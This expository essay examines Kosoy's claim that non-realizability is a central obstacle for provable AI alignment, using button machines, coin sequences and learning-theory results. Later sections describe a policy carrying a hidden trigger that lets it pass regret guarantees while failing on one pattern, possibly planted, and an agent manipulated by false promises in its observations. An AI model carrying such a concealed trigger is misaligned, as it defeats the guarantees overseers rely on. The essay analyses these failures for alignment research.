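# Is non-realizability the central obstacle for a theory of AI alignment?

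## What it means for the truth to lie outside an agent's hypotheses

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what the people they serve want. Some researchers hope to solve part of it with mathematics, by proving theorems that would let us conclude, before switching a system on, that it will behave well. These theorems usually describe a learning agent, which is a program that starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, observes what happens, and acts on the hypotheses that fit best. They also usually assume that one of those hypotheses is exactly right. When none of them is, learning theorists call the situation non-realizable. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, argues that this is the normal situation for any AI in the real world, partly because no program can hold a perfect model of a world that contains the program itself.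 Kosoy therefore thinks a theory of alignment has to work in non-realizable situations.

Judging that argument takes a handful of concepts, and a very simple machine is enough to introduce most of them.

### A machine with two buttons

Suppose an agent faces a machine with two buttons, A and B. On every round the agent presses one of them, and the machine either pays out a coin or doesn't. The machine is the *environment*, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations. It is described by a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of presses and payouts. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent presses after every possible history. One policy is to always press A. Another, called the trial policy from here on, is to press B ten times, then stay with B if it paid at least five coins and otherwise switch to A for good.

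The agent knows that A pays half the time. It considers two possibilities for B, which pays nine times in ten if the machine is generous and once in ten if it is stingy. These two environments are its *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it can consider. Its *prior* is the probability it gives to each before the first press, say 0.2 for generous and 0.8 for stingy. After each round the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the rule multiplies, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, even if that hypothesis is true, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

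*Regret* is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for the environment it is in. Over 1,000 rounds on the generous machine, always pressing B earns 900 coins on average and always pressing A earns 500, so "always press A" has a regret of 400. On the stingy machine the same policy has no regret. The trial policy loses about four coins on the stingy machine by pressing a bad button ten times, plus a fraction of a coin for the rare case in which those presses mislead it. On the generous machine it loses almost nothing. Its regret therefore stays below five coins on either machine. This is a small example of a *performance guarantee*, a theorem that bounds regret for every environment in a stated set.

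The guarantee holds only for machines in the stated set. Suppose B actually pays nine times in ten for its first ten presses and never again, which neither hypothesis describes. The trial policy collects about nine coins and then presses B another 990 times without a payout, for a regret of roughly 495. This contradicts no theorem, since the guarantee didn't cover this machine. An agent that kept updating would have lost little, because after eight or so failures in a row it would have decided that the machine was stingy and gone back to A. But the guarantee didn't cover that agent on this machine either, so its good result would have been luck.

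A setting is *realizable* if the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment, and *non-realizable* otherwise. Statisticians call non-realizability *misspecification*, meaning that a model or prior leaves out the truth.

### What a grain of truth buys

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment non-zero probability. The phrase comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in a repeated game, each responding as well as possible to private beliefs about the other. They showed that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses, both will eventually predict the play accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

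Behind this stands an older result, the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Write P for the true probabilities of events and Q for the agent's, which are an average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior. If the truth has prior weight w, then for every event E

Q(E) ≥ w · P(E).

So the agent never gives probability zero to something that might really happen, which is the only condition the theorem requires. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* fully proves the strong form of the conclusion: with true probability one, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any future event, given what has happened so far, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

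The mechanism is easiest to see in a case that Leike works through, where the environment produces a fixed binary sequence. Each time the agent bets on the wrong symbol, it had given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability that Q gives to the whole sequence so far at least halves with every mistake. That probability can never drop below w, the prior weight on the truth, so the agent can make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. If w is one in a million, the limit is 19 mistakes.

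An agent that gives the true hypothesis even a tiny prior probability will predict accurately in the long run, which is why the assumption appeals to theorists.

Even when the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge along the path it actually follows, but its beliefs about what would have happened under another policy may stay wrong forever. This can happen in the two-button example if the machine is generous but the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.2. The agent then expects B to pay 26 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is worse than A, so it presses A if it only cares about the next coin. The payouts from A are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they carry no information about B, and the probability of "generous" is still 0.2 after a million rounds. The agent predicts the results of its own presses perfectly well, yet it loses an average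 of 0.4 coins a round by not pressing B. In Leike's terms, the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not the value of those it does not take.

An agent that looked further ahead would do better here. With 1,000 rounds to go, it would estimate that ten trial presses of B cost about three coins on average, for a prospective gain of nearly eighty. Looking ahead does not solve the problem in general, because of traps, which are discussed below.

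### Three sequences of coin flips

What happens without the grain of truth? *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism (a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part), has a good example with nothing in it but coin flips. The agent takes no actions and only predicts. It assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely beforehand. From these assumptions follows Laplace's rule of succession:

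chance of heads on the next flip = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7. After 10 flips with 7 heads, the rule gives 8/12, or 0.667. After 100 flips with 70 heads it gives 71/102, or 0.696, and after 1,000 flips with 700 heads it gives 0.6996. By the law of large numbers, the estimate converges to 0.7 with probability 1 as the number of flips grows.

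Strictly speaking, even this prior has no grain of truth. It spreads its probability smoothly over all biases from 0 to 1, so any exact value, including 0.7, gets probability zero. QuantEcon gives the example of a simulated coin with bias 0.65, where the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply and the convergence rests on other results. The agent gets a weaker kind of merging, in which its forecasts of the next few flips become accurate but its opinions about the entire infinite future need not. That is enough for most purposes, but it means that when the hypothesis class is a continuum, the class can contain the truth even though the prior gives it probability zero.

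Now suppose the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. No biased coin behaves like this, so the prior is misspecified. The rule gives a probability of heads of 2/3 after one flip, 1/2 after two, 3/5 after three, 1/2 after four, and 51/101 after 99, and it converges to 1/2. The agent misses the pattern completely, but 1/2 is the best description in its hypothesis class, and it gives the correct estimate of 50 heads in the next hundred flips.

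The last sequence comes in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. It is as orderly as the alternating one and a child could continue it. Laplace's rule does this:

| At the end of block | Heads / flips so far | Chance of heads by the rule | What comes next | Flips of the next block during which the rule favours the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 head) | 1 / 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2 tails | 1 |
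| 2 (2 tails) | 1 / 3 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 4 heads | 1 |
| 3 (4 heads) | 5 / 7 | 6/9 = 0.667 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 4 (8 tails) | 5 / 15 | 6/17 = 0.353 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 5 (16 heads) | 21 / 31 | 22/33 = 0.667 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 6 (32 tails) | 21 / 63 | 22/65 = 0.338 | 64 heads | 21 |
| 7 (64 heads) | 85 / 127 | 86/129 = 0.667 | 128 tails | 43 |

After every block of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, just before a long run of tails. After each successive block of tails, the probability is closer to 1/3, just before a longer run of heads. However much data the agent sees, its forecast keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and each swing lasts about twice as long as the one before. At the end of block 7, the agent would expect about 85 heads in the next 128 flips, and there are none. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the puzzles that arise when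 an agent is part of the world it reasons about, lists endless oscillation of this kind first among the things that can go wrong without realizability, followed by problems that include badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages.

Whether misspecification does harm depends on the environment and on what the agent does with its forecasts. Leike describes a recipe, due to Shane Legg, for defeating any predictor by always making the next symbol the one the predictor considers less likely. Applied to Laplace's rule, with heads whenever the rule is evenly split, the recipe produces heads, tails, heads, tails. This "harmless" sequence is the worst possible one for someone who must call every flip and always picks the side the rule favours, because they would be wrong every time the rule favoured a side. On the doubling blocks, the same person would be right about two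 times in three. A wrong model can therefore be fine for estimating a long-run average and hopeless for calling the next flip, or the reverse. Legg's recipe also shows that no choice of prior avoids the problem altogether, because every predictor has some perfectly regular sequence that defeats it.

Pure prediction still has *agnostic guarantees*, which bound a predictor's loss relative to the best available hypothesis without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of each of its hypotheses by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. Theorists know far less about agents whose actions change what they see. Li (2025) calls the theory of learning from labelled examples "more or less complete", but devotes a thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, to asking whether comparable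 guarantees can exist for agents that must explore and live with the later effects of their mistakes.

### Traps

Acting adds a difficulty that prediction doesn't have. Suppose the first press permanently determines whether the machine pays a coin every round or never pays again. On one such machine, pressing A first makes it pay and pressing B first means it never pays again. On another, the reverse is true. Suppose also that the agent's hypothesis class contains exactly these two environments. If the agent presses A first with probability p, its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is 1,000 × (1 − p) on the first machine and 1,000 × p on the second, so it is at least 500 on one of them whatever p is. Learning can't prevent this, because the agent can only tell the machines apart by making the first press, which is irreversible.

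The ruinous press is a *trap*, an action with bad consequences that the agent can never undo. The setting is realizable, and the prior may well give the true machine a probability of one half, far more than realizability requires. Traps are therefore a separate problem from non-realizability, although real environments are likely to present both. Leike notes that, because of traps, no policy's regret per round falls to zero in every environment. The usual response is to study only environments that let the agent recover from its mistakes, such as those in which it can get from any state to any other.

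An agent can also do badly because it wrongly believes there is a trap. Suppose an agent faces the generous form of the ordinary two-button machine, and its prior gives 99.9 percent to the hypothesis that pressing B jams the machine for good and 0.1 percent to the truth. It expects to earn less than one coin from switching to B for the next 1,000 rounds, against 500 from A, so it presses A. Pressing A gives it no evidence about what B would do, so the 99.9 percent never changes. Leike proves a general version of this result and calls such a prior dogmatic. For any computable policy, some prior makes a Bayesian agent stick to that policy to avoid "hell", a state with no reward ever after, as long as the policy's expected future payoff stays above some small amount. That prior still gives some probability to every environment in Leike's very broad class. The agent can therefore have a grain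 of truth in its prior and predict its own future correctly, yet never learn that button B is safe.

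## What Kosoy claims, and how strong the claim is

Kosoy is worried about agents that lack even a grain of truth. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research hosted by Daniel Filan, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a long account of her research programme, she gives reasons to think that any AI we could build will be such an agent. She doesn't number the steps of the argument, but they are roughly these:

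1. We want to prove, in some mathematical model, that an AI will be aligned.
2. The proof has to cover an agent that we could build, and such an agent can only use hypotheses that it can compute with.
3. Hypotheses that an agent can compute with are simpler than the agent.
4. The real world contains the agent, other agents of similar complexity and a great deal else. It is therefore more complex than any of the agent's hypotheses, and none of them describes it exactly.
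5. A guarantee that assumes realizability does not apply to an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

It follows that a proof of alignment needs a guarantee that holds in non-realizable settings.

Kosoy's first premise is that *if* we want alignment to be provable, we will have to deal with non-realizability. Someone who hopes to make AI safe by testing and monitoring it therefore need not accept the rest of the argument. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, says in a comment under the 2023 agenda that the main plan is a provably aligned AI, "perhaps modulo a few reasonable assumptions about the real world". But Ogren thinks the theory is far more likely to help in smaller ways, for instance by making other researchers aware of a pitfall they hadn't noticed.

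The proof would have to include a performance guarantee. It isn't enough for an agent to act optimally under its own prior, since the agent that wrongly feared button B did that. Low regret wouldn't be enough by itself either, since the agent's reward also has to track what people want.

The fifth premise is close to a matter of definition, and the earlier button example illustrates it. On AXRP Kosoy went further and said that when the prior leaves out the truth, there are no guarantees about what Bayesian reasoning will do. She made an exception for *ergodic* environments, roughly those that settle into a stable long-run pattern of probabilities. Physical systems do this when they reach thermal equilibrium, but she pointed out that everything interesting happens before then, and that the equilibrium of the whole universe is its heat death. Two years later, in the agenda, she wrote more mildly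 that Bayesian inference has "only fairly weak guarantees" in the non-realizable setting. The milder claim is correct, because the bound on a Bayesian predictor's logarithmic loss that Demski and Garrabrant describe requires neither a true hypothesis nor an ergodic environment.

That leaves the middle of the argument, which is where the interesting claims are.

### Why an agent doesn't fit into its own hypotheses

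Kosoy starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so an agent on real hardware must use a smaller hypothesis class. The 2023 agenda has a short argument about what that class can contain.

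Suppose an agent that runs on real hardware can learn any hypothesis in its class, meaning that it ends up acting almost as well as possible if the hypothesis is true. Once it has learned, the agent is itself a near-optimal policy for that environment. So every hypothesis in a learnable class must have a near-optimal policy that is feasible to compute. Kosoy adds that this *usually* means the hypothesis is feasible to simulate too.

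The "usually" is needed. Imagine that the two-button machine also has a panel of lights, which flash in a fixed pattern that no program can compute. The best policy may still be to press B forever, which is trivial. But the lights are observations too, so a Bayesian agent can't simply leave them out of its hypotheses. It has to hold some computable theory of the lights, and every such theory is false, including the modest one that each light comes on at random half the time. (Whether this particular falsehood does any harm is another matter. Here it wouldn't.)

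On AXRP, Kosoy said that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." Leike's dogmatic prior still contains a grain of truth, but the priors of the agents Kosoy has in mind do not. Filan asked whether such an agent could average over a large set of probability distributions. Kosoy replied that the average is just another distribution the agent has to be able to compute, so it will also be simple.

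The third premise, *irreflexivity*, is that an agent can't hold a hypothesis as computationally complex as the agent itself. When Filan asked why an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, Kosoy gave two explanations.

One explanation is about computing cost. Say an agent can carry out a million steps of computation between one action and the next, and it spends them running 1,000 hypotheses side by side. Each hypothesis then gets 1,000 steps on average. A hypothesis about a world that contains an exact copy of the agent would need a million steps for the copy alone. Cutting the class down to one hypothesis doesn't help either. Write c(agent) for the number of steps the agent uses per round and c(h) for the number needed to run hypothesis h. The agent has to run h and then do something with the result, so

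c(agent) > c(h).

But if h contains the agent, then running h includes running the agent, so

c(h) ≥ c(agent).

These two claims can't both be true. The agent may well have a copy of its own source code, but it can't run that code to completion inside itself before it acts.

This reasoning assumes that there is no shortcut for predicting the agent. An agent that always presses A is easy to predict, even for itself, because a one-line hypothesis predicts every press. So the argument applies to agents whose choices depend on working through their hypotheses, which is the kind that a theory of intelligent agents is about.

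The other explanation is a paradox. Suppose the machine has a screen that announces, before each round, which of two buttons the agent will press, and the agent always presses the other one. No announcement can be correct, however powerful the computer behind the screen. The same thing can happen inside an agent, because taking a prediction of its own next action into account might change that action. Kosoy compares this with the self-referential paradoxes of logic.

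The two explanations apply to somewhat different cases. The paradox arises only if the agent learns the prediction, so an observer who keeps the forecast secret can be right every time. The resource argument rules out an internal model even for an agent that never defies a prediction, but it assumes that the agent has limited resources. The problem would remain without those limits. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so, as Kosoy notes, it has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

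### Embedded agents, self-modification, other agents and Newcomb's problem

Kosoy uses irreflexivity to connect non-realizability to several puzzles that researchers had been working on at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate in 2021.

**Embedded agency** is the study of agents that are part of the physical world. The standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, models the agent as an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world. But a real AI runs on a physical computer. If one of its sensors is a thermometer near the processor, the next reading depends partly on how hard the processor is about to work, so predicting the reading exactly would require predicting the agent's own computation. Brittany Gelb argues more generally in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that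 once the environment includes the agent, it is more complex than the agent, and irreflexivity puts it outside the hypothesis class. Kosoy said only that embedded agency is "closely related" to non-realizability. That seems right, because embedded agency also raises questions that don't seem to be about missing hypotheses, such as how to represent human values that aren't about anybody's inputs and outputs.

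Self-modification runs into the same limit. An agent deciding whether to rewrite part of itself has to predict how the new version will behave, and the new version is at least about as complex as the old one. Gelb connects this to the problem of keeping a system aligned as it changes. An agent might build a successor more intelligent than itself, or its training might produce a subsystem with a different objective, and in neither case could it check the result beforehand with a perfect simulation. A proof of alignment would be of little use if it stopped holding the first time the system upgraded itself.

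**Other agents** are a source of non-realizability even if we ignore the rest of the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each want an exact hypothesis about the other. An agent must be more complex than anything it models exactly, so Alice would have to be more complex than Bob and Bob more complex than Alice, which means at most one of them can succeed. In Kosoy's version, Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice and never finishes. This makes it very hard for two sophisticated players to meet the condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, a difficulty theorists call the grain of truth problem.

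Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein offer a partial solution. They give every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and that answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. In the 2023 agenda, Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Someone would have to coordinate the agents' designs in advance, and an AI can't count on that with its competitors, and certainly not with people.

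**Newcomb's problem** is the least obvious case. A very good predictor, usually called Omega, offers you two boxes. You may take the first box alone or take both. The second always has $1,000 in it. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Suppose you treat the contents as already settled, with some fixed probability p that the first box is full. Then the expected amounts are

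- first box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Yet people who reason like this walk away with $1,000, and people who take one box walk away with $1,000,000.

In a related puzzle, counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Someone who would pay gains an average of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary calculation favors keeping the $100.

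Filan suggested on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism was meant both to cope with worlds outside the agent's hypotheses and to handle predictors like Omega. Kosoy answered that the second is "really a special case of the first". If Omega can predict the agent, the agent can't also predict Omega, because the agent would then have a perfect prediction of itself. So Omega's world isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

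This reduction may be incomplete. The puzzle specifies exactly what Omega does, yet philosophers who accept the description still disagree about how many boxes to take. They have a hypothesis in the everyday sense, but no agreed way to decide when the world depends on what kind of decision-maker you are as well as on what you do. Kosoy can reply that an ordinary hypothesis leaves out this dependence. It lets observations depend only on what has already happened, but Omega fills the box before the agent acts, based on the agent's policy. The case is therefore non-realizable in her technical sense. It is less clear whether a better set of hypotheses would settle the philosophical argument or just build in one side's answer.

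### Identifying a function without being able to compute it

Vinayak Pathak made the most direct challenge to the middle premises in a comment under Gelb's post. Pathak accepts that a learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but asks when a learner needs an exact simulation at all.

The example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A *clique* is a group of points that are all joined to one another, and an *independent set* is a group in which no two are joined. The learner knows that a secret function returns either the size of every graph's largest clique or the size of every graph's largest independent set, and it may ask for the function's value on any graph. No known algorithm computes either size efficiently on large graphs, so the learner can't simulate either hypothesis. It can still identify the function with one question, by asking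 for the value on a graph of 50 points that are all joined to one another. The largest clique in that graph has 50 points and the largest independent set has one, so the function measures cliques if the answer is 50 and independent sets if it is 1.

Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute. This fits the classical theory of learning from labelled examples, where the standard measure of difficulty is the VC dimension. As Pathak explains elsewhere, the VC dimension depends only on how many different ways the hypotheses in a class can label sets of points.

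The reply Pathak received was that this is true but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. More importantly, it is extremely implausible that any hypothesis class meets three conditions at once:

- we can specify it in practice
- an agent can feasibly learn it
- it contains an exact description of the real universe.

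"In practice" means without already being close to omniscient. We build learning systems because there is a lot we don't know, and because writing in what we do know by hand would take too much work. So the class has to be very broad, with little information about the world built into it.

Any two of the three conditions are easy enough to meet together. The two hypotheses about button B are simple to write down and learn, but they don't contain the universe. The class of all computer programs takes one line to specify, and it contains the universe if physics is computable, but no feasible agent can learn it. A class containing only the exact truth needs no learning, but only someone who already knew everything could write it down. It's hard to see what a class that met all three conditions would look like.

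Pathak's learner also gets less than an agent usually needs. It knows which function it is dealing with, but that doesn't help it predict the number the function gives for a graph of 1,000 points, so an agent couldn't use this knowledge to bet on the number. Identifying the truth is enough only when the best action doesn't depend on such details, as with the machine whose lights nobody can predict.

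Still, the objection does change the argument. Pathak's example shows that a learner's class can contain something too complex for the learner to run, so premises 2 and 3 can't rest on a theorem that rules this out. They rest instead on a judgement about the classes that people could actually specify and agents could actually learn. That judgement is very plausible, and Kosoy claims no more than that in the agenda, which says "typically" and "usually". Pathak also doesn't dispute the fifth premise. Commenting on a different proposal, for proving an AI safe relative to a model of the world, Pathak wrote that if we don't know what happens when the real world deviates from the model, "then we have a problem".

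### Necessary, a common root, or the central obstacle

Kosoy's argument, if it works, could be taken to show that a theory of alignment has to work under non-realizability, that non-realizability lies behind several other problems, or that it is the main obstacle to such a theory. Her support for these three claims differs.

Kosoy clearly asserts that handling non-realizability is necessary. On AXRP she called it "one of the issues" that anyone who wants provable alignment must deal with. In the 2023 agenda she says that even if we arbitrarily assume there are no traps, a satisfactory theory of performance guarantees would still require a good understanding of reinforcement learning in the non-realizable setting. In a post that MIRI first commissioned, Gelb thanks Kosoy for comments and likewise says that a theory of agents that interact with the physical world is unrealistic if it doesn't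 address the problem.

The agenda also gives a more general argument for why technical questions like non-realizability matter to alignment. For any aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand, an AI either has it or lacks it. If the AI lacks it, Kosoy argues, the AI is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If the AI has it, we don't know why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large effect that nobody accounted for is likely to make us miss. Every fundamental question about agency would therefore matter to alignment. The strength of this argument depends on how small the target is, which Kosoy assumes. The argument also can't show that non-realizability matters more than other gaps in our understanding of agency, since it applies equally to all of them.

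Kosoy asserts the second claim too, within limits, and she became more confident of it over time. Appel and Kosoy first presented their theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They said it was made to solve non-realizability and also led naturally to a way of handling Newcomb-like problems. They called its applications to embedded agency, reflection and interactions between several agents more speculative. A year later, on AXRP, Kosoy said that multiple questions "hit this non-realizability obstacle". She called predictors a special case of it and said one can view an agent's reasoning about itself as another.

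But she doesn't trace everything back to it. The 2023 agenda lists five key problems for a theory of agents:

1. computational resource constraints
2. frequentist guarantees (her term for performance guarantees), with three subproblems: traps, password guessing games and nonrealizability
3. value ontology
4. Cartesian privilege
5. descriptive agent theory.

Non-realizability is Subproblem 2.3. Value ontology, which concerns goals about things the agent can't directly observe, has a separate entry, although it largely overlaps with the point about human values that Kosoy had raised under embedded agency two years earlier. In the agenda she also derives non-realizability largely from the first problem, since limited computing power forces a realistic agent to leave out most environments. The first problem is therefore more fundamental than non-realizability, at least for agents less powerful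 than AIXI.

Kosoy doesn't make the third claim in any of these texts. She doesn't rank the five problems, and she writes in the agenda that her programme hasn't so far hit any obstacle that casts doubt on the whole endeavour. She comes closest to singling out non-realizability when she discusses the second problem. She says there that traps and password guessing games are faults in how theorists usually define a guarantee, whereas non-realizability might be a fault in how they define the agent. That would make it a deeper fault than the other two, but she is comparing difficulties within only one of the five problems.

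Readers might come away with a stronger impression because non-realizability has been central to Kosoy's work. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described infra-Bayesianism as a theory that she and Appel came up with to solve this problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an outside assessment of what the theory can prove, likewise describes guarantees in general environments as the theory's main motivation. Kosoy has continued this work, and her list of posts includes new papers on infra-Bayesian learning from May 2024 and April 2025.

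Kosoy's proposed solution to alignment, Physicalist Superimitation, also depends on this work. It is a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them. The procedure relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends infra-Bayesianism to agents that don't assume they have a privileged place in the universe. Kosoy writes in the agenda that she doesn't currently see how to reproduce that extension with any other approach to non-realizability. So if infra-Bayesianism were the wrong answer to Subproblem 2.3, her plan for the other problems would be at risk too.

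## How agents fail in environments they did not consider

If Kosoy's argument is right, the usual guarantees don't cover a realistic agent. That alone is no reason to expect failure, because an agent can do well without a guarantee, as the one that kept updating on the two-button machine did. Four small examples show how an agent can fail, though some need much stranger assumptions than others.

### A policy that fails on one pattern

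Suppose an agent has two actions, X and Y. X always gives a loss of 0, and Y always gives a loss of 1. After each action the agent sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its loss. The agent should always choose X.

The agent's hypothesis class contains every environment in which the observations are independent random draws, with probabilities that may depend on the action just taken. One possible policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 010101... and switches permanently to X as soon as they deviate.

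To score this policy over a long life, we discount the future. A loss t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as a loss now, where γ is slightly below 1. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a scale on which losing 1 every round comes to exactly 1. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern is still intact after t of them with probability 1/2^t, so the regret is

(1 − γ) × (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + ...) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2).

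For γ = 0.99, the regret on a fair coin is 0.0198. The worst independent source produces 0 about three quarters of the time. Because the pattern begins with a 0, this source keeps it going slightly longer on average than a fair coin does, and the regret rises to 0.021. The regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so learning theorists would say that the policy has learned the class.

If the world does alternate between 0 and 1, the same policy plays Y forever, and its regret is 1, the highest possible. A little noise in the world doesn't necessarily prevent this. The policy could tolerate a small number of deviations from the alternating pattern, growing with the square root of the number of rounds, and independent draws would still almost never make it play Y for long.

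This policy is contrived, and ordinary learning algorithms don't behave like it. An algorithm that usually repeats whichever action has led to less loss so far, and occasionally tries the other, would settle on X in the alternating world too. An agent that minimizes expected loss under its prior would also settle on X, because Y is worse than X under all of its hypotheses. The example therefore shows only that low regret throughout a hypothesis class doesn't imply sensible behaviour outside it.

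A training process that scored policies only in environments with independent observations would barely distinguish this policy from "always play X", so it might not remove the flaw. But it wouldn't reward the flaw either, and a rule with an exception is more complicated than a rule without one. The flaw would probably have to arise by accident or be planted by somebody. Ruling it out would take a theory of which policies training tends to produce, which a regret bound doesn't provide.

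### Widening the class

The obvious fix is to enlarge the hypothesis class to include every environment with a finite number of hidden states, even random ones, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other. A two-state machine can produce 010101..., so a policy that learns this class can't keep failing there.

It can fail somewhere else. A whole number is *square-free* if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free and 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The square-free sequence has a 1 in position n if n is square-free and a 0 otherwise. It begins 11101110011011101010, and a short program can continue it forever.

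No machine with finitely many states can generate the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. The output of a deterministic machine must eventually repeat with some period m. If n is a square-free position in the repeating part and p is a prime that does not divide m, then one of the positions n, n + m, n + 2m and so on is a multiple of p². That position holds a 0 in the sequence, but the repetition requires a 1. A random machine with finitely many states also fails, because the probability that it generates the first t terms falls to zero as t grows.

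So we can take a policy that learns the larger class and alter it to play Y while the observations match the square-free sequence. The altered policy's regret still goes to zero in every environment in the class, though this takes longer if the environment is a machine with enough states to copy the sequence's first million terms. In an environment that produces the full square-free sequence, the altered policy plays Y forever.

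A flaw that only one random-looking string could trigger would hardly matter, since the world is very unlikely to produce that string. The square-free sequence is more worrying because it is perfectly regular, and a world outside the class might naturally produce it.

We could keep widening the class, but no agent that runs on a computer can use a class that covers every computable environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the reason to an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The argument works much like Legg's recipe for defeating a predictor. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence that defeats it, so no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. An average over all computable hypotheses learns them all, but as Sterkenburg explains, that average isn't computable.

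Widening is still worth doing because it pushes the failures onto more complicated sequences. We can't determine mathematically whether those sequences are rare in practice, because that depends on the world.

### An agent that believes false promises

The two failures so far occur only if the agent chooses a bad policy when better ones are available. An agent can also fail while acting optimally for its prior, even if none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

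In a variant with the same two actions, each observation of a 1 adds 10 to the agent's loss, and a 0 adds nothing. The agent's actions have no effect on the observations, so it should still always play X. But the agent doesn't know this, and under some of its hypotheses, playing Y now leads to fewer 1s later.

By round 100, the observations have repeated a message in Morse code several times: if the agent plays Y until round 1,000, a long run of 0s will follow. The agent complies, but the 0s don't come. A new message says that the last one was a lie but this one is true, and asks for Y until round 10,000. Each later promise has a deadline ten times as late as the one before.

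Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for each promise there is a hypothesis under which the messages appear as described and that promise is the first to be kept. Broken promises don't count against the later hypotheses, which predicted them. Suppose also that each of these hypotheses has twice the prior weight of all the later ones combined, and that no other hypothesis makes the messages at all likely. Then each time a promise is broken, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the next one being kept, though 1/2 is enough for what follows.

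Say a promise begins in round t and asks for Y until round 10t. In return it offers one 0 in place of a 1 for each Y, delivered in the same order from round 10t on. Every Y then costs 1 immediately and, if the promise is true, saves 10 after a delay of 9t rounds. Obeying is worthwhile if

½ × 10 × γ^(9t) > 1.

This means that γ^(9t) must be greater than 1/5, or

t < ln 5 / (−9 ln γ) ≈ 0.18 / (1 − γ).

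The agent's lifespan is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 10,000 at γ = 0.9999, since later rounds count for little. So the agent obeys every promise that begins in the first 18 percent of its life, and it plays Y for at least that long, apart from the first hundred rounds or so. That first 18 percent has a discounted weight of 1 − 5^(−1/9), or about 0.16. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the regret stays at 0.16 or more as γ approaches 1.

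The weak point is the prior, which gives almost no weight to the possibility that the messages mean nothing. Suppose we add that hypothesis with a prior of one in a million. It is true, so the setting is now realizable, and each broken promise rules out a competing hypothesis. If the promises have prior weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, an agent patient enough that discounting doesn't matter will stop obeying only after the fourteenth promise, which runs until round 10^16. A grain of truth in the prior eventually corrects the agent's behavior, but this can take longer than the agent will exist.

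A more natural prior might avoid the problem. If "the promise is true" and "the promise is the reverse of the truth" are about equally simple, a prior based on simplicity should give them similar weight, so the expected gain from obeying roughly cancels out.

### What Solomonoff induction can learn anyway

The standard simplicity prior comes from *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over all programs that could be producing it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

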